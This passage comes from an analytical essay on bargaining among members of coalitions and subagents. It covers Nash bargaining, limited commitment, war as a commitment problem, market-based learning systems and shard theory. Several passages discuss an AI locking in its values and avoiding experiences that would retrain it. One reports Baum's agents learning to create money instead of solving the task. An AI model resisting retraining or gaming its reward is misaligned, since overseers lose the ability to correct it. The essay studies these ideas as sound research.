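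An observer who sees only the choices may mistake this for drift that nobody agreed to. If the robot gives Alice the whole cake, she may have won a bet or she may have tampered with the robot. The observer could check by running a copy of the robot with a green cake. A robot settling a bet would give that cake to Bob. This test doesn't work for patience, because Ana's weight grows whatever happens. But under the agreement her weight relative to Ben's should grow by a factor of 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 every day, and an observer who knew their discount factors could check whether the couple's choices fit that rate. If Ana had bullied Ben into giving way, there would be no reason to expect the choices to fit it.

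By Strotz's test, the later agent should confirm the earlier plan. The coalition with its shifted weights does, but its members may not all agree. Alice still confirms the plan. Bob, once he has seen that the cake is red, would rather have half of it than none, though he can still think he was right to accept the bet, given what he believed at the time.

Ben's regret is different because he could foresee it with certainty. When he sold Ana his day-four money for 3 up front, he knew he would have nothing on day four and would wish he had something. He sold it because, at a discount factor of 0.5, the money was worth only 0.6 to him at the time. By day four he had spent the 3, and the money he had given up was worth the full 10 to him.

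Each man therefore has a reason to break the agreement once he has received his benefit from it. Critch and Russell note that the advantages of such contracts depend on whether the members are willing to uphold them after the bets are settled. Alice and Bob's robot can hand over the cake itself, but Ana has to rely on Ben to let her keep the money.

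## Renegotiation when members can withdraw or gain power

Ben agreed to let Ana have all the money on day four, and by then he wishes he hadn't. If nobody can hold him to the agreement, he can threaten to end it unless she gives him better terms. How much he gets depends partly on what each of them would get without a deal, which economists call the disagreement point.

### Splitting 100

Suppose Ana and Ben run a market stall every Saturday. It earns £100, neither can run it alone, and each would earn nothing without it. Their utility is linear, meaning every extra pound is worth as much to them as the last. They split the money equally.

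A café then offers Ben £20 to work there on Saturdays instead. He would rather keep the stall, but he no longer faces a choice between the stall and nothing, so he asks for more than £50. The bargaining solution of the mathematician John Nash gives one answer to how much more. It picks the division that maximises the product of the two members' gains,

(a − d_A) × (b − d_B)

where a and b are the utilities Ana and Ben get from the agreement, and d_A and d_B are what they would get without it. With linear utility, the product is largest when the gains are equal. Together they now earn £80 more than they would apart, so each should gain £40. Ben gets 20 + 40 = £60 and Ana gets £40. The product is 40 × 40 = 1,600, while an equal split would give only 50 × 30 = 1,500.

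Unlike a weighted sum, this solution doesn't depend on the units used to measure each member's utility. Doubling all of Ben's utilities, including d_B, doubles the product for every division, so the same division is still best. The shape of a member's utility function does affect the result. If Ana's utility were the square root of her money and neither had an outside offer, she would get only about £33 of the £100, because each extra pound would add less to her utility than the one before.

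Some members may also be better bargainers than others. *Does the grand coalition form?* (Heitzig, 2026) discusses a weighted version in which each member gets what she would have had without the agreement, plus a fixed share of the surplus. If Ben's share of the surplus is three quarters, the café's offer entitles him to 20 + 60 = £80. His bargaining power depends on both what he would have without the agreement and his share of the surplus, and the offer changes only the former.

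Ana can reasonably reply that Ben would be £30 a week worse off in the café job than under the equal split, so she has little reason to believe he will leave.

### Moving only as far as necessary

In a limited-commitment contract, the members keep their existing shares until one of them would do better by leaving. They then raise that member's share just enough to make staying worthwhile. If the café offers Ben £20, nothing changes, because he already gets £50. If it offers £60, Ana has to raise his share to £60. If the offer later falls back to £20, Ben keeps his £60, because neither of them would do better by leaving.

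The table compares this with using Nash's solution to bargain again after every offer, assuming that each offer is unexpected and then seems permanent.

| Café's offer | Ben's share if they bargain afresh | Ben's share under limited commitment |
|---|---|---|
| £0 | £50 | £50 |
| £20 | £60 | £50 |
| £60 | £80 | £60 |
| £20 again | £60 | £60 |
| £0 again | £50 | £60 |

Under limited commitment, Ben's share depends on the best offer he has ever had as well as on today's. It would fall only if Ana received an offer above £40. This history dependence persists after the offer that caused it has gone, as when an employee uses a rival's job offer to win a pay rise and keeps the rise after the rival stops hiring.

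Ligon, Thomas and Worrall (2002), in *Informal Insurance Arrangements with Limited Commitment*, derived this rule for two households whose incomes vary from year to year. The households help each other in bad years, but no court enforces the arrangement. A household that breaks it gets no more help and may also face a penalty, such as a reprimand from the village council. The arrangement can last only if neither household would gain by breaking it, whatever has happened so far.

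As in the last section, the households' relative weight equals the ratio of their marginal utilities. Ligon and his co-authors proved that each combination of incomes has a range of relative weights at which the best sustainable arrangement can operate. If last year's weight falls within this year's range, the weight stays the same. Otherwise it moves to the nearest end of the range, where one household is only just willing to stay.

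The rule doesn't automatically return shares to their earlier level, because a lasting reward makes people more willing to give. If one household has a good year and helps the other, and the next year is ordinary for both, the first household still gets the larger share, as if the other were repaying a loan. The proof requires at least one household to be risk-averse. Ana and Ben have linear utility, so they gain nothing from steady shares, and their stall only illustrates the rule.

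### How much the members can share

Kocherlakota's *Efficient Bilateral Risk Sharing without Commitment* (1993) gives an example in which no agreement to share everything can last. Restated in terms of grain, the example has two farmers, and chance decides each year which one harvests 100 sacks and which harvests nothing. A farmer's utility is the square root of the number of sacks he gets, and each year counts half as much as the one before.

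If they always split the harvest equally, each gets √50 ≈ 7.07 every year, worth 14.14 in total. But a farmer who has just harvested 100 sacks could keep them all and never share again. He would get 10 this year and an average of 5 a year after that, worth 15 in total. Equal sharing therefore breaks down the first time anyone has a harvest.

They can still share a smaller amount. Suppose that whoever has the harvest keeps 64 sacks and gives away 36. This is worth 8 to him this year and an average of (8 + 6)/2 = 7 in later years, which again adds up to 15. That is just enough to keep him in the agreement, and he would leave if he had to give away any more.

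Equal sharing becomes possible if next year counts at least 59% as much as this year. Kocherlakota (1996), in *Implications of Efficient Risk Sharing without Commitment*, found the same pattern more generally. If people are patient enough, the best sustainable agreement eventually reaches full sharing and their relative weight stops changing, but if they are less patient, the weight keeps changing forever. In an earlier draft, he adds that in the impatient case, the chances of different divisions in the distant future don't depend on the starting terms.

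A better fallback can make both farmers worse off. Suppose a charity promises three sacks in any bad year to a farmer who has no one to share with. Keeping the whole harvest and leaving is now worth 10 + (10 + √3)/2 ≈ 15.87. Of all the lasting rules that treat the two farmers alike, the best for whoever has the harvest is to keep 90 sacks and give away 10. That is worth only 15.81 to him, so no agreement survives. In a bad year, a farmer now gets three sacks from the charity instead of the 36 his neighbour used to give him. Ligon and colleagues similarly argue that if households could store savings for themselves, leaving the agreement would become more attractive, which might leave them worse off overall.

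Members also have better fallbacks when several can leave together. Bold, in *Implications of Endogenous Group Formation for Efficient Risk-Sharing*, points out that the usual models let a whole group coordinate but assume that members who break away can't coordinate with each other. If they can, the terms needed to keep one member depend partly on the current incomes of others who are also close to leaving.

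A change of weight under limited commitment can be an agreed shift. In these models, the members foresee every possible combination of incomes and settle at the start what will happen in each, so they have already agreed even to a concession that one of them extracts by being ready to leave. The same concession is unagreed drift if Ana and Ben never discussed outside offers and the café's offer surprised them.

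### When power is about to shift

So far, members have reacted to outside payoffs after those payoffs changed. Members who expect a change may fail to reach an agreement that would benefit them all.

Suppose two countries share a river worth 100 a year, and each discounts the future by a factor of 0.9 per year, so the river's present value is 1,000. Either country can start a war, which would destroy a fifth of the river's value and give the rest to the winner permanently. One of them, the rising country, would win a war this year with probability 0.2, but from next year it would win with probability 0.8.

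If the declining country fights now, it can expect 0.8 × 800 = 640, and its rival can expect 160. Both would do better by dividing the water 70 to 30 for ever, which is worth 700 and 300. But next year the rising country could get 0.8 × 800 = 640 by fighting, so it won't accept less than that. This leaves at most 360 for the declining country. If it waits, it can get at most all of this year's water and what its rival leaves it afterwards,

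100 + 0.9 × 360 = 424

So it fights now, and the two countries together lose 200.

This is the commitment problem. Powell (2006) gives a general condition under which bargaining fails in this way. Let B be the total value of the benefits, M₁ and M₂ what the rising and declining sides can each secure today by using force, M₁′ what the rising side will be able to secure next period, and δ the discount factor. Bargaining breaks down if

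δM₁′ − M₁ > B − (M₁ + M₂)

The left side measures the shift in power, and the right side is the surplus the two parties would save by not fighting. In the river example, the shift is 0.9 × 640 − 160 = 416 and the surplus is 200.

The declining country fights to avoid the peace it would have to accept once its rival had grown stronger. Neither country is mistaken about the other. Fearon stresses in *Rationalist Explanations for War* that the declining side can understand its rival's motives perfectly and needn't fear a later attack. The rising side may therefore gain by giving up some of its future strength. If it could limit its later chance of winning to 40%, its rival could get as much as 712 by waiting and would have no reason to fight.

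Concessions can cause the same problem when they themselves shift power. In Fearon's example, the Winter War followed Finland's refusal in 1939 to cede some tiny islands that Stalin apparently thought necessary to defend Leningrad. One of the Finns' main reasons for refusing was that they expected him to use the islands to press for more.

Powell argues that members can bargain even over something they can't divide, because they could award it by lottery, with the same odds as a fight but none of the damage. The difficulty is holding the loser to the result, as it was with David's die.

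### Improvements that hand over later decisions

A member can also lose power because of a decision that benefits her. Suppose a founder runs a small firm that pays her 50 a year and its investors 30. If she gave the investors a majority on the board, they would put in more money, and the firm would pay her 60 and them 50. But they could then vote to sell the firm to a competitor, which would leave her with 20 a year and them with 80.

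Everyone prefers the larger firm to the present one. But if the founder's annual discount factor is 0.9, staying in control is worth 500 to her and giving it up only 60 + 0.9 × 200 = 240, because the investors will sell after a year. So she keeps control, and the firm stays small. She would give up control only if her discount factor were below 0.25, because she would then care more about the extra 10 this year than about the later sale.

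In *Dynamics and Stability of Constitutions, Coalitions, and Clubs*, Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin (2012) developed a general theory of groups whose decisions determine who will hold power later. They found that members may resist a change that would benefit the group because it would lead to further changes they don't want, and that an arrangement can be stable because its alternatives are unstable. The founder keeps control because the enlarged firm would not last. If a law prevented the investors from selling, it would last, and she would give up control.

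The outcome therefore depends on who has control at the start. A firm that begins under the founder's control stays that way, while an otherwise identical firm that begins with the investors in the majority is eventually sold. In Acemoglu and colleagues' theory, the arrangement that eventually lasts also depends on the one the group started with.

### The right to end an agreement

Under the assumptions of Heitzig's August 2026 paper, a coalition of everyone that any member can end is more likely to last than the founder's difficulty might suggest. The paper considers players who sign binding agreements, which may later become parts of larger ones. Everyone covered by a new agreement must consent to it. One rule for ending an agreement requires the consent of everyone in the largest agreement that contains it, while the other lets any signatory end it alone. Under both rules, ending an agreement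 also ends every larger agreement built on it.

Heitzig proves that once players reach an agreement that covers everyone, it lasts under either rule, however patient they are. Suppose Ana and Ben have an agreement and then sign a larger one with Carla. Cancelling only the larger agreement would return Ana to the position she chose to leave when she signed it. She could end both agreements by cancelling the one with Ben, but she could have done that before Carla joined, with the same result. If she had preferred that result, she wouldn't have signed the larger agreement.

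The proof assumes that each set of agreements always yields the same payoffs. For example, a café can't make Ben a new offer after everyone has signed. The result therefore shows that a right to terminate does no harm by itself when nothing outside the coalition changes.

Showing that the full coalition will form is harder. It forms if there are only three players, if the players are impatient enough, or if every player prefers every version of the full coalition to every smaller arrangement. Otherwise the players may disagree about when to sign, because the terms depend on which smaller agreements are in force at the time. A player who expects better terms later has a reason to hold out, and the more patient she is, the less she loses by waiting.

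Heitzig shows that the players can't keep forming and ending smaller agreements in a fixed cycle forever, but he leaves open whether they might do so at random. The answer is also unknown for patient players if any signatory can end an agreement and they divide only the immediate gains from each new one. He considers this the most realistic combination for the carbon-trading agreements between countries that motivated his model. If the players instead divide the long-term gains, and every agreement is worth having to its signatories in the long run, the full coalition forms within a few steps under either termination rule.

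The model also assumes that players can make side payments of any size. It leaves out withdrawals where one member goes and the rest carry on, which is how people leave most clubs and many companies.

### Evidence from households and villages

In the late 1970s, Britain transferred a substantial child allowance from fathers to mothers. This gave economists a good test of whether couples behave like a single agent. If a couple pools its income and has one fixed set of goals, its spending should depend on how much money comes in, not on who receives it. Most differences between spouses' incomes make a poor test because they may reflect choices the couple made together, such as who would work longer hours. The policy change largely avoids that problem.

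Lundberg, Pollak and Wales (1997), in *Do Husbands and Wives Pool Their Resources?*, used the national Family Expenditure Survey to study spending on clothes. They found strong evidence that families began to spend more on women's and children's clothing relative to men's at the time of the reform. Later work with records of individual households found shifts in spending on a wider range of goods, but no similar shifts among married couples without children, which makes a general change in fashion a less likely explanation.

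The reform also turned a tax credit into a direct payment, so some of the effect may have come from the form of the payment rather than from who received it. Even so, the finding is good evidence against complete pooling.

It is weaker evidence of renegotiation. The couples might always have followed a rule that whoever receives money decides how to spend it, in which case the reform changed their spending under an existing agreement. Or the mothers might have used their new income to bargain for a larger say. Both explanations fit the records of spending on clothes. Couples who married after the reform could have taken it into account from the start, so its effect on bargaining may not have been permanent.

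The reform may have changed a mother's position within the marriage more than her prospects if she left. A mother who separated and kept the children would presumably have received support for them under both systems. If she and her husband stayed together but stopped cooperating, though, she could now buy the children's shoes without asking him.

Ligon and colleagues tested limited commitment more directly, using household income and consumption records from three Indian villages. If the households had fully pooled their risks, each household's consumption would have followed the village's total rather than the household's own income. An earlier study by Townsend had found that a household's own income also mattered.

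To apply their rule, Ligon and his co-authors set the initial relative weights from each household's consumption in the first period. They then predicted consumption from the households' later incomes, choosing the levels of patience, risk aversion and penalties for breach that gave the best fit. They compared these predictions with those of full pooling. They also tried a version of limited commitment without memory, in which the weights return to their starting values whenever possible.

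The version with memory did best in all three villages. It fully explained how consumption responded to changes in income over time, but wealthier households consumed less than it predicted. The comparison between the two versions is the most useful result on stability. It suggests that concessions in these villages outlasted the shocks that caused them, but doesn't show that threats to leave were the reason. Altruism matters as well, according to a study of India and Pakistan by Foster and Rosenzweig that Ligon and his co-authors cite.

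### A part of a mind that cannot leave

This evidence is about groups of people, and the argument about war is about countries, so neither shows that the parts of a single mind bargain in the same way.

The most obvious difference is that a part of a mind, such as a student's wish to play games, can't leave as Ben can when he takes a job at the café. But Nash's solution requires only that each member gets something if they fail to agree, even if no one leaves. The child benefit reform suggests that what people can do without leaving may matter a great deal.

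Suppose a student has 100 free hours before an exam, and treat her interests in studying and in playing as members with linear utility. Without a truce, she sits at her desk and keeps getting distracted, so each interest gets the equivalent of 30 good hours and she wastes the other 40. With a truce, Nash's solution splits those 40 hours equally, and each interest gets 50. She then buys a phone, which makes distraction easier. Without a truce, playing would now get 40 hours and studying 10. Nash's solution splits the remaining 50 equally, which gives playing 65 hours and studying 35. The interest in playing has gained 15 hours from its power to disrupt, even if she keeps to the truce and never touches the phone at her desk.

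Blocking can have the same effect, if one part can stop a plan from going ahead until it gets something in return. Sabotage is less promising as a threat. An urge that ruined the student's exam would harm the life that all her interests share, so the threat would work only if the urge were willing to hurt itself and the other interests expected it to. People can make such threats believable by building a reputation for carrying them out, but it is doubtful that an urge can, since it may not look ahead at all.

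Agreements within a mind could be either stronger or weaker because the parts can't leave. With no café to go to, each part loses more if an agreement breaks down, and the farmers' example shows that a worse fallback can support more sharing. But the farmers' agreement also depends on shutting out anyone who breaks it. The student can't shut out her wish to play, so the only penalty may be a return to the wasted hours at her desk.

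The commitment problem may transfer better. When the smoker destroys his cigarettes, the part of him that wants to quit is in command but expects to lose power within hours. He and his later self might both prefer a deal in which he smokes one cigarette that evening and no more. But once he has lit the first, nothing holds him to the rest. So, like the declining country, he uses his power while he has it, and wastes a packet of cigarettes. Ainslie's personal rules are a way to avoid this waste. However, a single hyperbolic discounter who foresaw his craving would also destroy the cigarettes.

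It is also very hard to measure what each part would get without an agreement. An observer can look up what the café pays, but not what the wish to play games would get on its own. If she infers this disagreement point from the truce it is supposed to explain, she can explain any truce. She would do better to record how the student spends several weeks with no timetable and use that to predict the timetable the student later adopts.

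The stall example suggests another test. Suppose a dieter's cravings grow stronger during a stressful month, and she relaxes her rule to allow dessert on weekdays. Fresh bargaining predicts that she will return to the old rule when the stress passes, while limited commitment predicts that she will keep eating dessert on weekdays. If she does keep eating it, though, she may have formed a habit.

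## Parts that gain influence through reward or profit

The dieter who still eats dessert on weekdays after her stressful month may do so because dessert was pleasant, which made her more likely to choose it again, and not because she struck a bargain with her cravings. In theories built on this idea, a part gains influence when its past actions brought reward or profit and loses it when they didn't, without any negotiation. The interests in Ainslie's theory compete partly in this way, because reward sustains whichever mental processes lead to it.

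Computer scientists have designed programs with internal markets, in which the program's parts use money earned from earlier actions to buy the right to act. Shard theory applies a similar idea to brains and neural networks, which have no money and whose parts nobody designed.

### Two bidders and a food van

Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, use an auction to show how an agent with limited computing power could learn to choose well. The agent makes one decision after another, and each choice brings a reward. It has a list of hypotheses, each of which recommends an option and promises a certain reward. In every round:

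1. Each hypothesis bids the reward it promises, or all its wealth if it has less than that.
2. The agent follows the highest bidder's recommendation.
3. The winner pays its bid and collects the actual reward.
4. Every hypothesis receives a small allowance, whether it won or lost.

The winner's new wealth is therefore

wealth + allowance + reward − bid

Suppose a program decides each morning whether a food van will sell ice cream or soup. One bidder always recommends ice cream and promises takings of £80. The other always recommends soup and promises £50. The ice cream bidder starts with £80 and the soup bidder with £60, and each gets an allowance of £10 a day. The weather is cold, so ice cream brings in only £25 and soup brings in £70.

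| Day | Ice cream's wealth | Ice cream's bid | Soup's wealth | Soup's bid | Van sells | Takings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | £80 | £80 | £60 | £50 | Ice cream | £25 |
| 2 | £35 | £35 | £70 | £50 | Soup | £70 |
| 3 | £45 | £45 | £100 | £50 | Soup | £70 |

On the first day, the ice cream bidder pays £80 for takings of £25 and ends up with £35. The next morning it still promises £80 but can't afford to bid that much, so soup wins. After three days, ice cream has £55 and soup has £130.

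The richer bidder doesn't always win, though. On the fourth morning, ice cream can bid £55 against soup's £50, so the van sells ice cream again. If it is still cold, the ice cream bidder drops back to £35 and has to save up again. If a heatwave has raised ice cream takings to £90, the bidder finishes the day with £100 and can bid its full £80 from then on. A bidder's wealth limits its influence, but soup's spare £80 gives it no extra influence as long as it promises only £50.

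In the full theory, the allowances shrink over time, but each hypothesis's total allowance still grows without limit. A hypothesis with a bad record can therefore always accumulate enough for another test.

Oesterheld and his co-authors call an agent a boundedly rational inductive agent if it meets two conditions. First, in the long run, it must not expect more reward on average than it gets. Second, if a hypothesis keeps promising more reward than the agent expects, the agent must keep testing it, and the total amount by which the rewards in those tests fall short of the promises must grow without limit. The auction satisfies both conditions. Oesterheld and his co-authors also prove that if one option in each decision is sure to give at least a certain reward, and the hypotheses can identify that option with little computation, the agent will eventually get at least that much on average.

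These guarantees hold even if the environment changes, but only in the long run. Savings from one season can keep a bidder in charge well into the next. Suppose soup has saved £1,300 over a long winter. In spring the freezer breaks, so ice cream is no longer available, and soup now brings in only £10 a day. A third bidder, with plenty of money, correctly promises £40 from salad. Soup still bids £50 and loses £30 a day after its allowance, but its savings let it win every auction for six weeks.

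### Baum's economy of agents

The agent in this theory seeks only the reward from its present decision. Suppose a bidder recommends closing the van for a day to repair the freezer. It pays £50 to win the auction and earns nothing. The ice cream bidder gets the benefit later, so the repair bidder goes broke.

The computer scientist Eric Baum addressed this problem in the 1990s with a system called Hayek. Its agents are small programs that bid for control, and each winner pays its bid to the previous winner. The repairer might pay £50 for control of the van and sell it the next morning for £80, because the ice cream bidder will pay more for a van with a working freezer. The repairer gains £30, though no customer paid it. A chain of agents lasts only if each one, on average, sells control for more than it paid, so bids have to rise as the system gets closer to its reward.

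Baum (1999), in *Toward a Model of Intelligence as an Economy of Agents*, tested the Hayek system on Blocks World, a simulated puzzle in which a program rearranges stacks of blocks. He reported that Hayek learned to solve harder versions than any earlier learning algorithm had. It could solve Blocks World problems in general only when given some simple ready-made features and rewards for partial progress.

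A later version received a reward only when it had finished copying a stack of coloured blocks. *Evolution of Cooperative Problem Solving in an Artificial Economy* (Baum and Durdanovic, 2000) reports that it solved almost all random problems with stacks 200 blocks high, while competing methods managed at most eight. In some of the block-copying experiments, the agents could use a built-in count of the blocks already in the right place. The system also learned to unscramble about half of a Rubik's cube.

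Baum and Durdanovic credit these results to property rights. One agent at a time owns the whole simulated world, no agent has to sell it, and whatever one agent pays, another receives. If the agents make only profitable trades, a newcomer can earn money only by increasing the total reward the system gets from the world. When the experimenters changed the rules so that agents could create money, the agents learned to do that instead of solving the puzzle. When money leaked out too fast, the economy collapsed, leaving essentially random agents.

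In such a market, an agent that spends its money on anything other than profit will go broke, so competition pushes a varied population towards whatever the world rewards. If the designer changes the reward, different agents will prosper and the aggregate preference will change, even though the auction works as before. Like an agreed shift, this change follows a rule fixed in advance, but the designer accepted that rule. The soup bidder was not asked, whereas Alice and Bob each chose the bet that moved their weights.

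### Newcomers

A market needs newcomers to adapt, but they can also disrupt it when nothing outside has changed. Baum claimed in *Toward a Model of Mind as a Laissez-Faire Economy of Idiots* that new agents could enter an early version of Hayek only if they had greater expected utility than their direct competitors. Kwee, Hutter and Schmidhuber had more trouble with newcomers when they rebuilt a later version in *Market-Based Reinforcement Learning in Partially Observable Worlds*. They found the system hard to keep stable, and it typically got stuck at stacks of five blocks. They had changed several details, so this isn't an exact replication.

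Kwee and his co-authors also started the market with five agents that together could solve any stack. This team reached stacks of 30 blocks within 1,000 problems. When they let the agents have children, progress became much slower. They think this was because a new child always won its auction and so interrupted a team that already worked.

The same system did stabilize in a small maze. The population grew to 1,000 or more agents, then shrank to eight, which kept to a nearly optimal solution. Their bids all converged to 100, the size of the reward, although some agents had about nine times as much wealth as others.

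In *Economy of Minds*, Qi, Su and colleagues (2026) revived Baum's design with agents built from language models. All the agents use the same unchanging model and differ only in their instructions, which specify when to act and what to do. A new agent gets a fixed bid just above those of its rivals, which guarantees it one trial. Every agent pays rent, and those whose wealth falls below zero disappear. The richest agents produce modified copies of themselves, but their wealth doesn't raise their bids. According to the Kempner Institute's *Building an Economy of AI Minds*, the societies tested so far have had 10 to 17 agents.

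On a set of mathematics problems, the market's accuracy rose from 15.9 percent to 57 percent in its best run, but the average run reached only 43.9 percent. A single agent that used the same model and could attempt whole problems got 51.9 percent, which is better than the market's average. On questions about company finances, the market did better than the single agent, averaging 52.5 percent compared with 45 percent.

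Qi and colleagues also removed parts of the market to see which mattered. Copying successful agents and replacing failed ones seem to have mattered more than the auctions. Without auctions, the average on the finance questions fell only to 48 percent. It fell to 33.5 percent when successful agents could no longer produce copies, and to 26 percent when the system stopped replacing failed agents with corrected ones.

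The order of the problems mattered too. A population that started with the easy mathematics problems ended at about 57 percent, compared with about 47 percent for one that started with the hard problems. In another experiment, broad ability didn't bring lasting influence, at least on the tasks tested. The researchers added a generalist that could use every tool, and it multiplied briefly but soon shrank back to a single agent, while two kinds of specialist grew to between five and eight agents each.

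Before testing a population, Qi and colleagues froze its members and their bids and stopped all payments. This is the simplest way to keep a market's goals stable, but it also prevents the market from learning from its mistakes.

### Shard theory

Quintin Pope and Alex Turner proposed shard theory in 2022, when Turner was at the Center for Human-Compatible AI. On this view, human values are made of shards, which are influences on decisions that have grown through reward and become active only in certain contexts. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022) gives the example of a person who sees a friend smile. This activates her brain's reward system, which strengthens the thoughts that led to the smile, such as deciding to meet the friend or tell a joke. She then becomes more likely to have similar thoughts in similar situations.

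The overview *Shard Theory* presents the theory as a research programme on how the rewards a learner receives shape the values it ends up with, in people and in machines. It combines several claims that could be true or false separately:

- Reward strengthens the computations that led to it, and need not itself become the goal. The person in the example may come to care about her friend, not about activity in her reward system.
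- The resulting influences depend on context. Her concern for her friend may be strong at dinner and absent at work.
- Some shards become sophisticated enough to negotiate with one another. The Alignment Forum's entry on *shard theory* suggests that this could explain why people act against their better judgement and why moral reflection changes their values.
- Strong shards can affect what the agent learns next, and so protect themselves.

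A bundle of habits would satisfy the first two claims, and a habit such as telling jokes needn't have goals of its own. Only the third claim implies that a person is a coalition, and it is much harder to establish. The programmer of an internal market can list its members, read their wealth and delete one to see what changes. To study shards this way, an investigator would first have to find them in a brain or a neural network.

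In *Shard Theory*, ErisApprentice (2024) compares the theory with research in psychology and neuroscience. The theory's emphasis on context fits what psychologists know about conditioning, but ErisApprentice objects that it leaves out top-down influences, which may make values less tied to particular situations. For example, someone who reads a book about factory farming may stop eating meat at home, in restaurants and at her mother's house, without first being rewarded for it in each place.

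A defender could reply that her existing shards negotiated the change, since the theory counts moral reflection as a kind of negotiation. That may be right, but the same reply would fit any change of heart. It would be more convincing if an investigator had identified the shards before she opened the book and predicted which would win.

### Can a strong part protect itself?

Shard theorists use the term "value drift" for a large change in the balance of power among everyday shards. If shards only responded to reward, a new job or drug could gradually remake a person's values. But shard theorists think established shards can often prevent such drift.

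In *peligrietzer's shortform*, a forum user imagines someone who tries taking ketamine before studying mathematics. The experience is rewarding, so it creates a shard in favour of doing it again, but a weak one, because a single reward strengthens a shard only a little. The experience also teaches her what the drug would lead to, and a powerful older shard that opposes this can outweigh the new one. She can therefore experiment fairly freely with little risk to her values, even if she doesn't reason about them.

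An older shard can keep a newer one from gaining strength only if it becomes active in time. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a student's concern for her exam has a strength of 10, and each pleasant evening on her phone adds 1 to the phone's pull. If she sees after the first evening that the phone threatens the exam, her concern prevents a second evening and the pull stays at 1. If she doesn't make the connection, the pull grows unopposed and reaches 11 after eleven evenings. By the time she notices the problem, her concern may be too weak to stop her.

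An agent that understands its own learning could avoid experiences that would change what it wants, the way many people refuse to try heroin because they expect to want more of it. It might also control which of its thoughts a reward strengthens, though people probably can't do this reliably.

*A shot at the diamond-alignment problem* relies on this kind of self-protection. It describes how developers might train an AI to value diamonds early on and keep it valuing them until it is intelligent and reflective enough to manage its own value drift. The AI would then lock in values centred on diamonds.

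The dangerous period comes before the AI can protect itself. To make it intelligent, its developers have to reward it for many things besides diamonds, such as understanding the world and using its memory well, and those rewards may create competing shards. The AI may also have learned early on to value something only roughly right, such as glittering stones instead of diamonds. Once it starts to reflect, the strongest shard may not prevail, just as a man who loves mocking his opponents may feel slightly uneasy about it and decide on reflection that the unease was right.

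A defender can answer that a diamond shard could steer the AI towards experiences that strengthen its interest in diamonds. This would help only once the AI can predict how experiences will change it. I think the argument about reflection is harder to answer, because it applies even if the diamond shard is still the strongest shard after training.

Internal markets give strong parts less protection. Suppose the soup bidder has £130 and bids £100 a day to shut out ice cream in cold weather. It earns only £70, so it loses money each time it wins. After three days it has £80 left, and ice cream, which has been saving its allowance, can match its bid. An owner in Baum's system has more protection because it can refuse to sell by outbidding everyone else, which costs it nothing because it pays itself. But it still can't bid more than it has, so a new agent may be able to outbid it.

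These limits assume that a bidder can't control which options the agent will have later. Oesterheld and colleagues let later decisions depend on earlier choices, so a bidder might recommend selling the freezer. If the sale brings in more than a day of selling soup, the agent has good reason to accept, and the van will never sell ice cream again. The agent can still satisfy the theory, which requires it to test recommendations only among the options it has. The soup bidder would then be safe from the ice cream bidder without having to outbid it.

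Shard theory assumes that strong parts often have this kind of control, because their choices determine what the agent experiences and therefore what it learns. One could test this by training an agent with one reward, then letting it choose whether to enter a room where a different reward would retrain it. Suppose entering brings a high reward and the agent has learned what the room does. An agent that simply follows reward should go in, while one whose established parts protect themselves should stay out. If it stays out, the experimenter would still have to check that it isn't just avoiding unfamiliar rooms.

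## Coalitions that keep a decision procedure instead of merging

Subagents that can protect themselves, as shard theorists think strong shards can, still have to act together as one agent. They could settle their differences by merging into a single utility function, which is in effect what David and John's best contracts do. In March 2025 Richard Ngo, who objects to modelling coalitions as weighted sums, proposed an alternative he calls coalitional agency. The members stay separate and agree on a decision procedure that is incentive-compatible, meaning that each member does best by following it honestly.

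### Two people who want all the cake

In Ngo's example, Alice and Bob have linear utilities, so a whole cake is worth exactly twice as much to each of them as half, unlike in their bet on the colour of a cake, where half was worth 20 and a whole one 30. Suppose they merge into one agent that maximises a weighted sum of their utilities, in line with Harsanyi's theorem. Whoever has the greater weight gets every cake. If the weights are equal, the merged agent is indifferent to who gets the cake, so something as trivial as Alice's plate being nearer could decide who gets it every time.

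The subagents could toss a coin to decide whose goals get more weight in the merged agent. But an agent that maximises expected utility can't prefer a toss to both of its outcomes, because the toss is worth the average of the two. It may prefer an even chance of £0 or £2 to a certain £1, but not to a certain £2. So the merged agent can't value the toss as a fair way to decide. The loser of the toss also gets nothing from the deal, so it has a strong reason to break it.

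More broadly, Ngo complains that nothing in the merged agent protects Alice's and Bob's separate interests. They can't foresee every choice it will face, so weights that looked fair when they merged may later leave one of them with nothing. They also need to know each other's utilities to add them up, and asking may be the only way to find out. If Bob exaggerates how much cake matters to him compared with the other things they share, a merged agent that believes him will give him more cake.

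### Fairness and the independence axiom

A merged agent can't prefer the toss because expected utility theory includes the independence axiom. The mathematician Scott Garrabrant, who studies idealised agents, rejects that axiom.

Suppose Ana and Ben have one ticket to a concert they both want to hear. As a couple, they are indifferent between sending Ana and sending Ben, but they would rather toss a coin than do either. This preference violates the independence axiom, as does the two-stage committee's preference for a coin toss between pepperoni and mushroom. The usual defence of the axiom is that only one side of the coin comes up, and what would have happened on the other side can't make the result better. Garrabrant answers that the other outcome can matter to agents who have made an agreement. He argues that rational agents should be able to lock in a value such as fairness because of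 what they agreed earlier, or even what they would have agreed.

Nash's bargaining solution also favours the toss. If going is worth 1 and staying at home 0, the product of Ana's and Ben's expected utilities is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 with the toss, and 0 if either of them takes the ticket without one.

The couple then has to remember the toss and treat it as final. Suppose Ana wins. If they consulted only their general preference for tossing over sending Ana, they would keep tossing until the concert was over.

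A defender of independence could say that Ana going after a fair toss and Ana going because she grabbed the ticket are different outcomes, so the couple can prefer the first without breaking the axiom. But like Wentworth's hidden variables, this defence would fit almost any choices. Either way, the couple can carry out its plan only if both keep to the toss, and Ben now wants to ignore the result.

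### Procedures that members can trust

Ngo models a better arrangement on the rule that one person cuts a cake and the other chooses a piece. Alice and Bob don't have to report their utilities or trust each other's promises. If Alice cuts the cake into two pieces she values equally, she gets half by her own standards whichever piece Bob takes. Bob gets at least half by his standards if he takes the piece he prefers.

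Even this rule doesn't always reward honesty. Suppose the cake is half chocolate and half vanilla, and Alice likes both equally but knows Bob cares only about chocolate. She can put 51% of the chocolate in one piece and everything else in the other. Bob takes the piece with more chocolate, and Alice gets almost three quarters of the cake. Cutting evenly is her safest choice, but not her best one if she knows his tastes.

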